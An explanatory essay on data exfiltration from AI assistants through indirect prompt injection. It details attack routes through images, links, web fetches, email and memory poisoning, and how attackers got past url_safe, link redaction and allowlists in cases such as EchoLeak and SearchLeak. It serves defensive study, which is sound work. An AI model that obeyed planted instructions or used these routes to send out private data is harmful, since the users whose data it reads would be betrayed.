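# How AI assistants leak private data through their outputs, and whether limiting output works better than filtering input

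## How an assistant that reads private files can leak them

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that fetches documents, emails or web pages relevant to a request and uses them to answer it. Microsoft 365 Copilot does this with a company's mail and files, and ChatGPT does it when a user connects a mailbox or has it search the web. These assistants are useful because they can read private material, but that access also means they can leak it.

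In security, exfiltration means moving private data to someone who has no right to it. With an assistant, this takes two steps. The assistant follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it reads, and then something it emits (an image, a link, a web request, an email, a file) carries the data to the attacker. Engineers can try to stop either step. An input filter is any measure meant to keep planted instructions from reaching the model or taking effect, including training and classifiers that scan incoming text. An output limit is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, on what the assistant may display, request or send.

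*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats leaks from working systems as a separate risk from the better-known problem that models sometimes recite personal details from their training data. It attributes these leaks to how the user, model and surrounding software interact, so cleaning the training data would not prevent them.

### From request to answer

Suppose an estimator at a building firm asks her assistant what she must settle before Friday's tender. Software around the model turns her question into a search of the mailbox and files she has permission to open, and picks out the passages that match best, such as part of a costing sheet and four of this week's emails. It then combines those passages with her question and the developer's standing instructions into one long text, called the prompt. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words)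 and writes its answer one token at a time.

The surrounding software then acts on what the model wrote. It displays most of the text, but some of it may be a tool call, a structured request for the software to do something, such as fetch a web page or send an email. The software adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes again.

The assistant searches with the estimator's permissions, so it can access anything she can. The attacks rely on this, as Microsoft (2025) explains in an account of its own defences. The model only produces text, and other software displays the image, opens the page or sends the email. Every leak therefore passes through ordinary software that a programmer can give fixed rules.

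### Planted instructions

An attacker can get in when the assistant combines retrieved text with the user's question. Anyone can email the estimator, and if the search retrieves a stranger's email, its text goes into the same prompt as her question. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. The victim may never see the instructions, since a model can read text on a page that is invisible to a person.

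The idea of attacking an assistant through the text it retrieves dates from February 2023. Simon Willison, a British programmer who writes about these attacks, had coined "prompt injection" the previous September, but most people then pictured a user typing malicious instructions directly into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker can instead leave text where the assistant will later find it, on a public page or in an email. They demonstrated this on the GPT-4 version of Bing's chat and on test applications of their own. Their list of likely harms already included an assistant that reads mail, looks up personal data and sends mail accordingly. They also noticed that some systems at the time filtered what the user typed but not the text they retrieved.

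Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem web programmers met decades ago, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that this fix can't work for language models because they don't separate instructions from data and only predict the next token from the text so far. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can always trick into using its privileges.

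Developers use special markers to label which parts of a prompt come from the developer, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether those labels govern what happens inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Only the label varied, so the classifier could learn nothing else. When they ran it on a conversation about gardening, its results followed the style of the text rather than the labels. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly labelled, 83% with every label removed, and 85% when the labels attributed the whole conversation to the user.

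The same measure predicted leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give up data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifier's confusion score was lowest to 70% when it was highest. This correlation could have another cause, but in a related test, Ye and colleagues reworded planted text to keep its argument but remove its borrowed style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and prove that no defence inside such a model can be perfect. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a given word gets the same embedding whether it came from the developer or from a stranger. Now imagine the best possible detector, one that looks at an internal representation and guesses whether its source was trusted. If both sources are equally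 common, its error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. At TV = 0 they are identical and the detector is tossing a coin. At TV = 1 they never overlap and the detector is always right. Any overlap leaves some error. The other half of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same internal sums from which the model's refusals and tool calls come, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of rewording or re-encoding a text.

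The theorem is narrower than its headline claim. Overlap is certain for raw embeddings, but Pant and colleagues only assume it deeper in the network, where each token's representation includes information from its context. Their formula also does not quantify the error in any real model, which might be tiny. The proof rules out a guarantee against error, but it does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

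### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an assistant is open to data theft when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot give the assistant instructions, and without external communication the data cannot reach the attacker.

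Of the three conditions for a leak, Willison (2026) calls the assistant's ability to send data out "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the assistant far less useful. Access to private data is usually the reason for having the assistant, and untrusted content is hard to keep out. An inbox, for example, has to accept mail from strangers to be useful. When the maker of the coding tool Cursor advised customers to connect only trusted sources, Willison objected in August 2025 that attackers have too many ways of slipping text in front of a model.

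Willison wrote in September 2025 that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If 300 attempts to get past a filter each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, should do better.

The record of past thefts gives the argument some support. Willison lists 14 reports of such thefts between April 2023 and February 2025, against products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others, and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel the data left through. But quick fixes to known channels are weak evidence about channels nobody has reported yet, and in the same essay he describes the ways a tool might communicate externally as "almost limitless". Even if external communication is the "easiest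 to restrict" of the three, restricting it is still hard.

### The case for defending the model

The opposing view is that leaks happen because the model obeys planted text, so the fix is to change which instructions it follows. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces unsafe answers, leaks and prompt injection to one root cause, a model following the wrong instruction. OpenAI trains models to put the system's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and tool outputs last. In each training exercise, a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, a lower-ranked message tries to get the model to break it, and a short script checks the result. After this training, a small model's score on one test of conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.76 to 0.91. The model also resisted more injections planted in tool outputs, but its win rate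 against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's construction instead. The software tracks which tokens are data, such as those from a file or an email, and rotates their embeddings by a fixed angle. The same word then has one representation as instruction and another as data, which removes the overlap that the simplest step of Pant and colleagues' proof depends on. This is real progress, although many attacks still succeed. Without any training against attacks, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

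Getting a model to ignore planted text would prevent harms that limits on output do not, such as a misled assistant giving its user a false summary or deleting her files. It would also protect every channel through which data could leak, including those the model's designers had never thought of.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that bad data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the model obeys no outside instruction. For example, an email might give a false address for the firm's accountant. If the user then told her assistant to send the accountant the books, it would follow her instruction but send them to the wrong person.

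OpenAI does not rely on training alone either. A day after the hierarchy paper, it published *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which borrows the terms "source" and "sink" from software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is an action that does damage. According to OpenAI, most attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because training leads the model to refuse, and a check on outgoing data is there for the ones that get through. So few people in this debate want only one kind of defence, but they disagree about which kind must work when the other fails.

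Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will not work, whatever the model writes. It classes its input classifier as probabilistic and its blocking of known routes for leaking data as deterministic, and says that nobody yet knows how to detect planted instructions deterministically.

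### How a web address carries data

One part of a web address names a server, the computer that will receive the request. The rest describes what the requester wants, and the browser sends that part to the server too. When someone uses a search engine, for example, their query usually appears in the address bar. The server's owner can log every address requested, so if an address contains a private fact, requesting it reveals the fact to the owner, whatever the server sends back.

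Images make this worse because browsers fetch them automatically. A web page usually holds only a picture's address, so the browser has to request the picture from that address when the page opens. It opens a link only when somebody clicks it. This is the difference between zero-click attacks, which require nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use, and one-click attacks, which also require a click.

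Developers have a few standard controls. Redaction removes a link or image, or turns it into plain text, before the answer reaches the screen. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and software blocks all others. A website uses a content security policy to limit where the browser may load images and other material from, usually with an allowlist. Redaction happens in the assistant's software and works only if that software recognises the address as an address. The policy takes effect later, in the browser, and can block an image that redaction missed. Companies often combine these controls. *EchoLeak* (2025), an account of a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, treats the input classifier, link redaction, image loading and the content security policy as separate obstacles.

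An allowlist restricts where an assistant can send data but doesn't check what the data contains. If a permitted site stores what it receives and shows it to an outsider, data can leak even when the allowlist is enforced. Willison calls finding sites that can't be used this way "a tricky proposition".

### One secret, four ways out

The only fact worth stealing in the estimator's costing sheet is that the firm will bid £4.2 million. One of the emails that the search picked out is from a rival, who planted an instruction in it for the assistant to pass the figure on. If the input filter misses the instruction and the model follows it, the result depends on the output channel, which is anything the assistant emits that can carry information to an outside party.

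If the answer contains an image whose address includes the figure, the estimator's browser sends the figure to the rival's server when it displays the answer, without her clicking anything. Software can prevent this at two points. The assistant's application can remove the image when it prepares the answer, and the browser can refuse to load the image after checking the content security policy.

With a link, her browser still makes the request, but only if she clicks. Redaction still works, and so does a warning that shows the full address before she leaves the page. A policy on images does not help, because it only controls what the page loads. Requiring a click adds little protection, because the link appears in an answer from an assistant she trusts and may look normal.

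A web fetch bypasses her browser, so the browser's policy doesn't apply. The model writes a tool call asking for a page, and a program, often on the assistant provider's own servers, makes the request. Nobody clicks anything, and nothing unusual may appear on the screen. The place to stop this leak is the program that carries out tool calls, which can check the address against an allowlist or apply another rule about which addresses the model may request.

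An assistant can leak data by email without using a web address. The mail service sends the message from the estimator's account, under her name. The designer decides whether a person must act before the email is sent. In Outlook, Microsoft has Copilot draft the text and leaves the user to approve and send it, which is somewhat less convenient. A designer who lets the assistant send email on its own can still have the mail software restrict the recipients.

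No single output limit described so far covers all four routes, and the bid can still leak if a company guards only three. An input filter covers all four, but if it misses an attack, the data can leave by any of them. Information-flow control labels data, such as the bid figure, by its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels before anything goes out. This would protect the figure on every route where the labels are checked.

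### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. He was considering a customer who gives confidential data to a service written by someone else. If the service leaks the data, he warned, there will generally be no sign of it. A language model is not itself designed to leak data, as Lampson's service might be, but planted text can make it do so, and the difference hardly matters to someone designing its confinement.

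*0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, summarises Lampson's classification of the ways data can leave a program. Legitimate channels are the program's declared outputs, such as the bill it sends. Storage channels are places where it explicitly writes data, such as files. Covert channels are mechanisms not meant for communication. For example, a program can make the whole computer run slower or faster, and an observer who watches the load can read a message in the pattern.

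Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that engineers can close the legitimate and storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones carries an unreasonable performance penalty. Lipner was writing about shared computers, where the penalty was lost speed, whereas an assistant's user might lose features instead.

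An assistant's most obvious channels are the ones in the estimator's case, which can carry a whole sentence. Covert channels carry less information. Microsoft gives the example of a tool call whose effect an attacker can observe. A misled assistant reveals a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, by either making the call or not.

An assistant that chooses freely among N permitted outputs can convey at most log₂ N bits with each choice, because a string of k bits can take 2^k different values. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, and a choice among eight conveys at most three. The actual amount is smaller if some outputs are much more likely than others, or if the observer cannot distinguish them all. The bits add up over repeated choices, so ten free yes-or-no answers can convey ten bits.

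Suppose the rival knows that the bid is one of 1,000 equally likely figures. Identifying it takes just under ten bits. A single reply chosen from eight fixed options can cut the candidates to 125, but it can't identify the bid. If the rival only wants to know whether the firm is bidding at all, though, one bit is enough to reveal that. The bound also holds only if N counts everything the observer can see. If the rival can also see when a reply arrives, each distinguishable delay counts as a further output, and the limit rises.

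## Images in ChatGPT replies, 2023 to 2026

The longest-running case of an assistant leaking data involves images, the first of the estimator's four routes. Researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023, and OpenAI was still strengthening its defence in 2026. Much of the record comes from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red. For most of that time, OpenAI had not published the rules for the checks he was testing, so some of what follows is an outsider's reconstruction.

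In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger describes a test against Microsoft's search assistant. He planted instructions on a web page, in the kind of text a visitor could leave as a comment. A user then chatted with Bing about the page. After two turns, Bing added an image whose address contained a summary of the conversation and a secret from elsewhere on the page. When the browser requested the image, it sent both to Rehberger's server. He added the two-turn delay to show that the planted text controlled the assistant throughout.

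Roman Samoilenko published a similar data-leaking attack on ChatGPT in the same month (Willison, 2023). Samoilenko's image was a single pixel, too small for the victim to notice. The instructions entered the chat when the victim pasted text copied from a website, so the attack worked without ChatGPT searching for or opening anything.

Rehberger reported the Bing leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem, although he dates the fix to May 2023 in Embrace The Red's 2026 post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. As far as he could tell, the main change was a content security policy that let Bing Chat load images from only four Microsoft addresses, which it needed for purposes such as showing the pictures it generated. Planted text could presumably still make the model include an image from another address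 in its reply, but the browser would refuse to fetch it. The policy also stopped Bing Chat from showing pictures directly from anyone else's website.

That fix protected only one product. In July 2023 Rehberger reported the same kind of leak in Azure AI Playground, a Microsoft site where developers try out models. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* records that Microsoft finished fixing this leak separately on 13 September, apparently by changing the model's text so that the page no longer recognised images in it.

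### OpenAI's first check

OpenAI took longer to act. Rehberger recalls that it had no bug bounty programme when he first wrote to it, and that it showed little interest in a fix. ChatGPT was still leaking data in December 2023, when he demonstrated the theft live on a volunteer. The next day he noticed that OpenAI had changed something.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the new check, which OpenAI called "url_safe". When a reply contained an image, the ChatGPT web page first sent the image's address to OpenAI's server and displayed the image only if the server reported that the address was safe.

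OpenAI did not say how its server decided which image addresses were safe. Rehberger tried 36 nearly identical addresses on his own site, and nine passed, for no reason he could find. He hoped the check was not just another language model. Anyone who inspects a page can see what its content security policy permits, but url_safe ran on OpenAI's server, where outsiders could not see how it made decisions. Willison (2023) called the fix "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked images from all outside sites. That would have removed every picture hosted elsewhere from ChatGPT's replies, while url_safe let some through.

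Other researchers tried to work out the rule. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that ChatGPT now loaded an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation. This is sensible because an assistant that can only repeat addresses cannot compose a new one with private data in it. However, a conversation also contains the pages the assistant has read, and an attacker may have written one of those. *HackedGPT* (2025), from the security company Tenable, later reported signs that the check depended on the domain's reputation, whether the address carried extra parameters, and what the conversation contained. OpenAI may well have changed the rule between the two investigations.

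The check did not stop the leaks. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) showed that an attacker could still extract personal data from ChatGPT running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, without any third-party tools. Schwartzman partly blamed a useful feature that let ChatGPT open any address at the user's request. Claude, Bing and Gemini did not allow this at the time.

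### The apps without the check

OpenAI had put the url_safe check in the web page, so each ChatGPT app had to make its own call to the server before showing an image. The iPhone app did not. Rehberger pointed this out in December 2023 and suggested doing the check on the server, which would protect every version of ChatGPT. He guessed that OpenAI had put it in the web page for speed, because ChatGPT displays its replies while the model is still writing them.

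The Mac app that OpenAI released in 2024 and the Android app also lacked the check. By then this mattered more, because ChatGPT had a memory that kept facts and preferences between conversations. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger describes how a single visit to a malicious web page could store a lasting instruction in that memory. The Mac app then sent the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered, in that conversation and later ones.

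In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI only that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration of the whole data theft, and in September OpenAI fixed the Mac app by blocking the images that carried the data out. This limited ChatGPT's output but did not filter its input, so a website could still write to its memory.

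### Domains that always passed

url_safe next failed on well-known sites. Rehberger reported several cases in October 2024, and Tenable reported another that December. In each case the check passed addresses on a large company's or organisation's domain, apparently because the domain was reputable, even though outsiders could make use of it. One of Rehberger's examples was a cloud storage service where any customer can open an account and read a log of the requests that account receives. Tenable's example was a search engine whose result links forward visitors to other websites, so an approved address led to an unapproved server.

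The companies were reputable, but the check should have tested who could read the requests sent to a domain instead of whether the domain was respectable.

OpenAI was slow to respond. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) records six requests for updates between 17 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, and the problem was unresolved when Tenable published. Rehberger found in 2025 that some of the weaknesses he had reported the previous October could still be exploited. He published a demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* but left out the planted text. By then, ChatGPT was adding material from the user's recent conversations to every new prompt, so an attacker could steal past chats as well as the current one. He urged OpenAI to publish the list of approved domains and to let business customers edit it.

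Tenable also tested a defence on the input side. ChatGPT passed much of its web browsing to a second model that had no access to the user's memories, so an attacker who misled that model should have found nothing to steal. But the first model reads the second model's reports, and Tenable used those reports to pass instructions to the first model. The separation added a step to the attack, and url_safe then had to stop the data from leaving.

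Rehberger reports that around August 2025 OpenAI strengthened url_safe enough to stop the attacks he had demonstrated. He had also noticed that the check was no longer visible in the user's browser, so OpenAI may have moved it to the server, as he had suggested. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* also credits OpenAI with improving the check. Tenable wrote in November 2025 that several of its findings remained valid on GPT-5, released that August, but it did not date those tests, so some may predate the change.

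### The public-address rule

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI explained its rule in a post, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, and an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The post describes an attack in which planted text gets the model to request a web address that contains private data. The model may make this request in the background, to load an image or preview a link, where the user never notices it.

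Under the rule, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and records the addresses it finds. This one has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. Any address it has recorded therefore existed independently of the user's conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's private data.

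Suppose the rival's email gets the estimator's assistant to write an image address containing her £4.2 million bid. That address did not exist until the assistant wrote it, so the crawler cannot have seen it. The software finds no match in the index, and the image does not load.

If the lookup finds a match, ChatGPT opens the article or shows the picture without asking the user. Otherwise, the software treats the address as unverified and either tells the model to try a different website or shows the user a warning headed "Check this link is safe". The warning says that nobody has verified the link and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. It also displays the address, with buttons to copy or open it. OpenAI advises users to leave the link alone and ask the model for another source if anything looks wrong. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT makes an exception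 for an address that the user enters in her own message, which it treats as safe for the rest of that chat.

Looking up an address in an index is much easier than filtering input. The software only has to check whether the index contains a particular string of characters. A classifier that reads incoming email has to judge whether an email is meant to deceive, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. This favours limiting output, but only for data that leaves in an address.

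### Why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites

OpenAI considered a simpler rule, letting the assistant open only well-known websites. One of its two reasons against this is that many reputable sites have addresses that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first domain can approve a link that leads to an attacker's server. Tenable had demonstrated this against url_safe, and lists of approved sites have also let data out at Salesforce, Superhuman and Anthropic. Redirects are less useful to an attacker under the new rule. A public address may still forward the browser to the attacker's server, but the address must match the index exactly, so the assistant cannot add the estimator's bid to it.

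The other reason is that a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, because people visit many sites besides the most popular ones. OpenAI fears that people who see too many warnings learn to click through them without thinking.

That objection also applies, to some extent, to the rule OpenAI chose. A crawler is unlikely to have recorded a page that went up a minute ago, or a link created for one person, such as an invitation to a shared document. Either could set off the warning even if it contained nothing private. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for the share of ordinary addresses that the index covers or the share of warnings that are false. Without them it is hard to say how much less useful the rule makes ChatGPT, or whether it interrupts people less than a generous list would.

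The warning also gives part of the decision back to the user. The data leaks if she opens the link, so the attack takes one click, and her only protection is what she can make out from a long address in a dialogue box. This is still better than how url_safe originally worked, when approved images loaded without a warning.

### What the guarantee covers

OpenAI says only that the rule should prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. OpenAI does not promise that a page is truthful, that a site won't try to manipulate its visitor, or that the model will ignore planted instructions. The rule also does not apply to data that leaves by a route without a web address, such as an email.

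The guarantee has a gap even for web addresses, which Rehberger says the paper acknowledges. A misled assistant can still reveal a little by choosing which public addresses to load, much as it can by choosing among fixed replies. Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to request the same address twice in one session. Either would make the leak slower and less reliable, but he had not tested whether OpenAI already did either. He concludes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI has made a significant improvement but has not solved the problem.

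OpenAI offers a stricter, optional Lockdown Mode for people with more to lose. It turns off images in responses, among other features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Willison infers from the decision to offer this mode, not from a test, that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attacker. OpenAI's own account of the rule gives little reason to dispute this.

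### One company, many products

Rehberger's main remaining worry was that OpenAI developers building new features might not know about the rule or might not use it. Those features would then leak data however good the rule was. He writes that he has often met this problem in his own work. It had already occurred in OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Android apps, and in Microsoft's Azure AI Playground.

Another example was public by the time OpenAI announced the rule. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, examines the website where developers build products on OpenAI's models and read logs of what those models wrote. It reports that the log viewer loaded images without an adequate check, as did several of the tools for previewing a new assistant. Data could therefore leak when a developer opened a log, even if she had blocked images in her own product. PromptArmor reported the flaw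 on 17 November 2025, and the contractor that sorts OpenAI's bug reports closed the case on 4 December as "Not applicable". OpenAI, which says it never saw the original report, reopened the case on 22 January 2026, six days before it published the rule, and said that a fix was under way.

In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) report that on 3 February they got ChatGPT's web tool to send an invented person's birthday to a server they controlled. Their server log shows that the request arrived, but not whether the rule had failed or OpenAI had not yet applied it to that tool.

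OpenAI has since extended the rule, which it now calls Safe Url. By March 2026 it covered pages and bookmarks opened in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. It also covered searches and page visits by Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature from which the ShadowLeak attack had extracted data in 2025. As a related control, small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that detects unexpected communication and prompts the user to approve it.

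Two further leaks used features where looking up an address gave no protection. In one, the feature was the isolated computer on which ChatGPT can write and run programs. OpenAI had blocked its ordinary requests to the internet, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could still leave. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) explains that the data could leave through the system that computers use to look up the names of websites. OpenAI said that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February.

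The other leak worked even in Lockdown Mode, the strictest setting available. ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page it has written, inside a sandbox meant to stop the page from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Check Point's finding that pop-up windows could escape those restrictions. In the desktop app, an attacker could use this to take chat data without a click from the victim. OpenAI fixed the preview on 18 September 2026.

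## Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using their mailbox, Teams chats, stored files and internal SharePoint sites. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send email to an employee who does. In January 2025, researchers extracted data from it with a single email, even though it already had a classifier on incoming text and limits on outgoing links and images. Its history therefore shows how both kinds of defence performed in one product.

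Three of the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot are well documented. Aim Security published EchoLeak in June 2025, and Varonis published SearchLeak a year later. Cato Networks, which had bought Aim in the meantime, published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. These companies sell security products and have an interest in making the attacks sound alarming, but Microsoft fixed all the flaws they reported.

### EchoLeak

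*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that anyone could start by sending one email from any address. The victim did not have to open the email, as long as she asked Copilot a question for which its search retrieved that email. When her browser displayed the answer, it sent private data out in the address of an image.

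Aim's researchers had to get past three defences. The first was Microsoft's XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifier, which is meant to stop planted instructions from reaching the model. It let the email through because the instructions looked as if they were meant for the recipient, as they are in much ordinary office email. Ravia thinks malicious emails like this one are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and says that developers have too few good examples of real injections to train a classifier on.

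The next defence was link redaction, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The redaction code recognised only the usual way of writing a link, but the page that displayed the answers accepted others. The researchers used one of those to get a link through, which gave them a one-click attack. Redaction missed images for the same reason, and a browser loads images without a click.

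The browser still blocked the image, because Copilot's content security policy allowed images only from a list of domains, most of them Microsoft's own. So the researchers looked for an approved domain that would forward requests to their server. SharePoint had a function that did this, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Then they found a service in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings program, that needed no invitation. The victim's browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Teams server requested it from the researchers' server.

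The browser enforced the policy correctly throughout, but the policy has no effect on what an approved server does next.

Anything in the model's context could leak this way, including the chat so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved to answer the question. The planted text also kept Copilot from listing the email as a source, so the victim had little chance of noticing. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Aim reported it in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted on 11 June that Microsoft had rolled out the fix. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

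### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a term to design defences around, and compares it to "buffer overflow", a term for bugs where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Programmers gave a separate name to overflows on the stack, where a program keeps track of what to do next. They could then build a specific defence, the stack canary, a known value in memory that reveals an overflow if it changes. Ravia wants defenders of AI assistants to have an equally specific target.

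Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In the estimator's case, the rival's email comes from outside the firm and should not affect what happens to the costing sheet. But the model has both in the same prompt and can apply the email's instructions to the sheet's contents.

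The term describes text from outside the company determining what happens to data from inside it. Software could partly check for this without judging whether an email is deceptive, because it can at least record where each piece of text came from. The case study *EchoLeak* recommends access control based on such records, along with better filtering and a stricter content security policy.

"Explicit consent" is harder to define. Suppose a client emails the estimator to ask for a delivery date, and she tells Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot then has to do roughly what an outsider's email asks, using the firm's internal schedule, and she would be annoyed if it refused. Her request presumably counts as consent to use the schedule, but it is much less clear that it covers the bid. Ravia's definition doesn't specify which data such a request covers.

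### Microsoft's account of its defences

Microsoft published its account on 29 July 2025, seven weeks after EchoLeak became public. The company explained what it was relying on but didn't mention EchoLeak.

Some of the measures are meant to prevent injection. Developers write standing instructions that make the model harder to mislead. They can also add a technique called Spotlighting, which changes how outside text looks so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The software can put a random marker at each end of the text, insert a special character between the words, or rewrite the text in a simple code that the model can read. In the standing instructions, developers tell the model not to obey anything marked in this way. To detect any injections that still occur, Microsoft uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injections in several languages, and keeps it updated.

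Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past these defenses, and says its approach does not depend on blocking every one. It also advises developers to treat injection as inevitable and design systems to contain it. In Copilot, containment has three parts. Companies can label sensitive files and restrict Copilot's use of them. Microsoft blocks known routes for data to leave. Where neither is enough, the user has to approve the action, for example by sending an email that Copilot has drafted.

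The standing instructions, Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are all probabilistic defenses in Microsoft's terms, while the deterministic measures restrict what Copilot can read or what data can leave. So Microsoft did not guarantee that it could prevent injection, and relied on containment for attacks its filters missed.

A deterministic measure guarantees protection only against a particular attack. But Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it also protects against the general class of flaws, including variants. It gives the example of Rehberger's report about images, after which it blocked that technique and took similar steps against others, such as certain untrusted links. SearchLeak and ReLeak both came later and test that claim.

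### SearchLeak

In SearchLeak, the attacker controlled a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft site. The link could include a search query, and Varonis's researchers found that the query could also contain instructions. Once the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched her mailbox as directed and put what it found in the address of an image, without her typing anything or clicking again. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists sign-in codes, email messages and meeting details among the things an attacker could take. Sign-in codes are especially useful to a thief because they often remain valid for several minutes.

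The Next Web describes three faults that the attack combined. One was that Copilot acted on the text in the link as if the user had typed it. This entry point differs from EchoLeak's and avoids much of the defence Microsoft had described in 2025. Anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag a link to a real Microsoft address. Spotlighting would presumably have had nothing to mark, because the text arrived where the user's own question goes. OpenAI's training, which teaches a model to rank its user above retrieved text, would have the same problem, because the model would rank the attacker's words as the user's.

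Another fault was that Copilot applied an output limit too late. A safeguard made the browser treat any image or link code in an answer as plain text, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

The remaining fault was in the content security policy, which allowed images from Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it is given in order to analyse it, so the victim's browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Teams relayed the request in the same way in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025, and a review of that list for services that fetch outside addresses should have found the problem. Microsoft may have done such a review and missed this function.

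Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. It was published on 4 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers, and lists no known exploitation. It doesn't specify which of the three faults Microsoft repaired. Repairing any one of them would have stopped this attack, but other attackers could still have used the remaining two.

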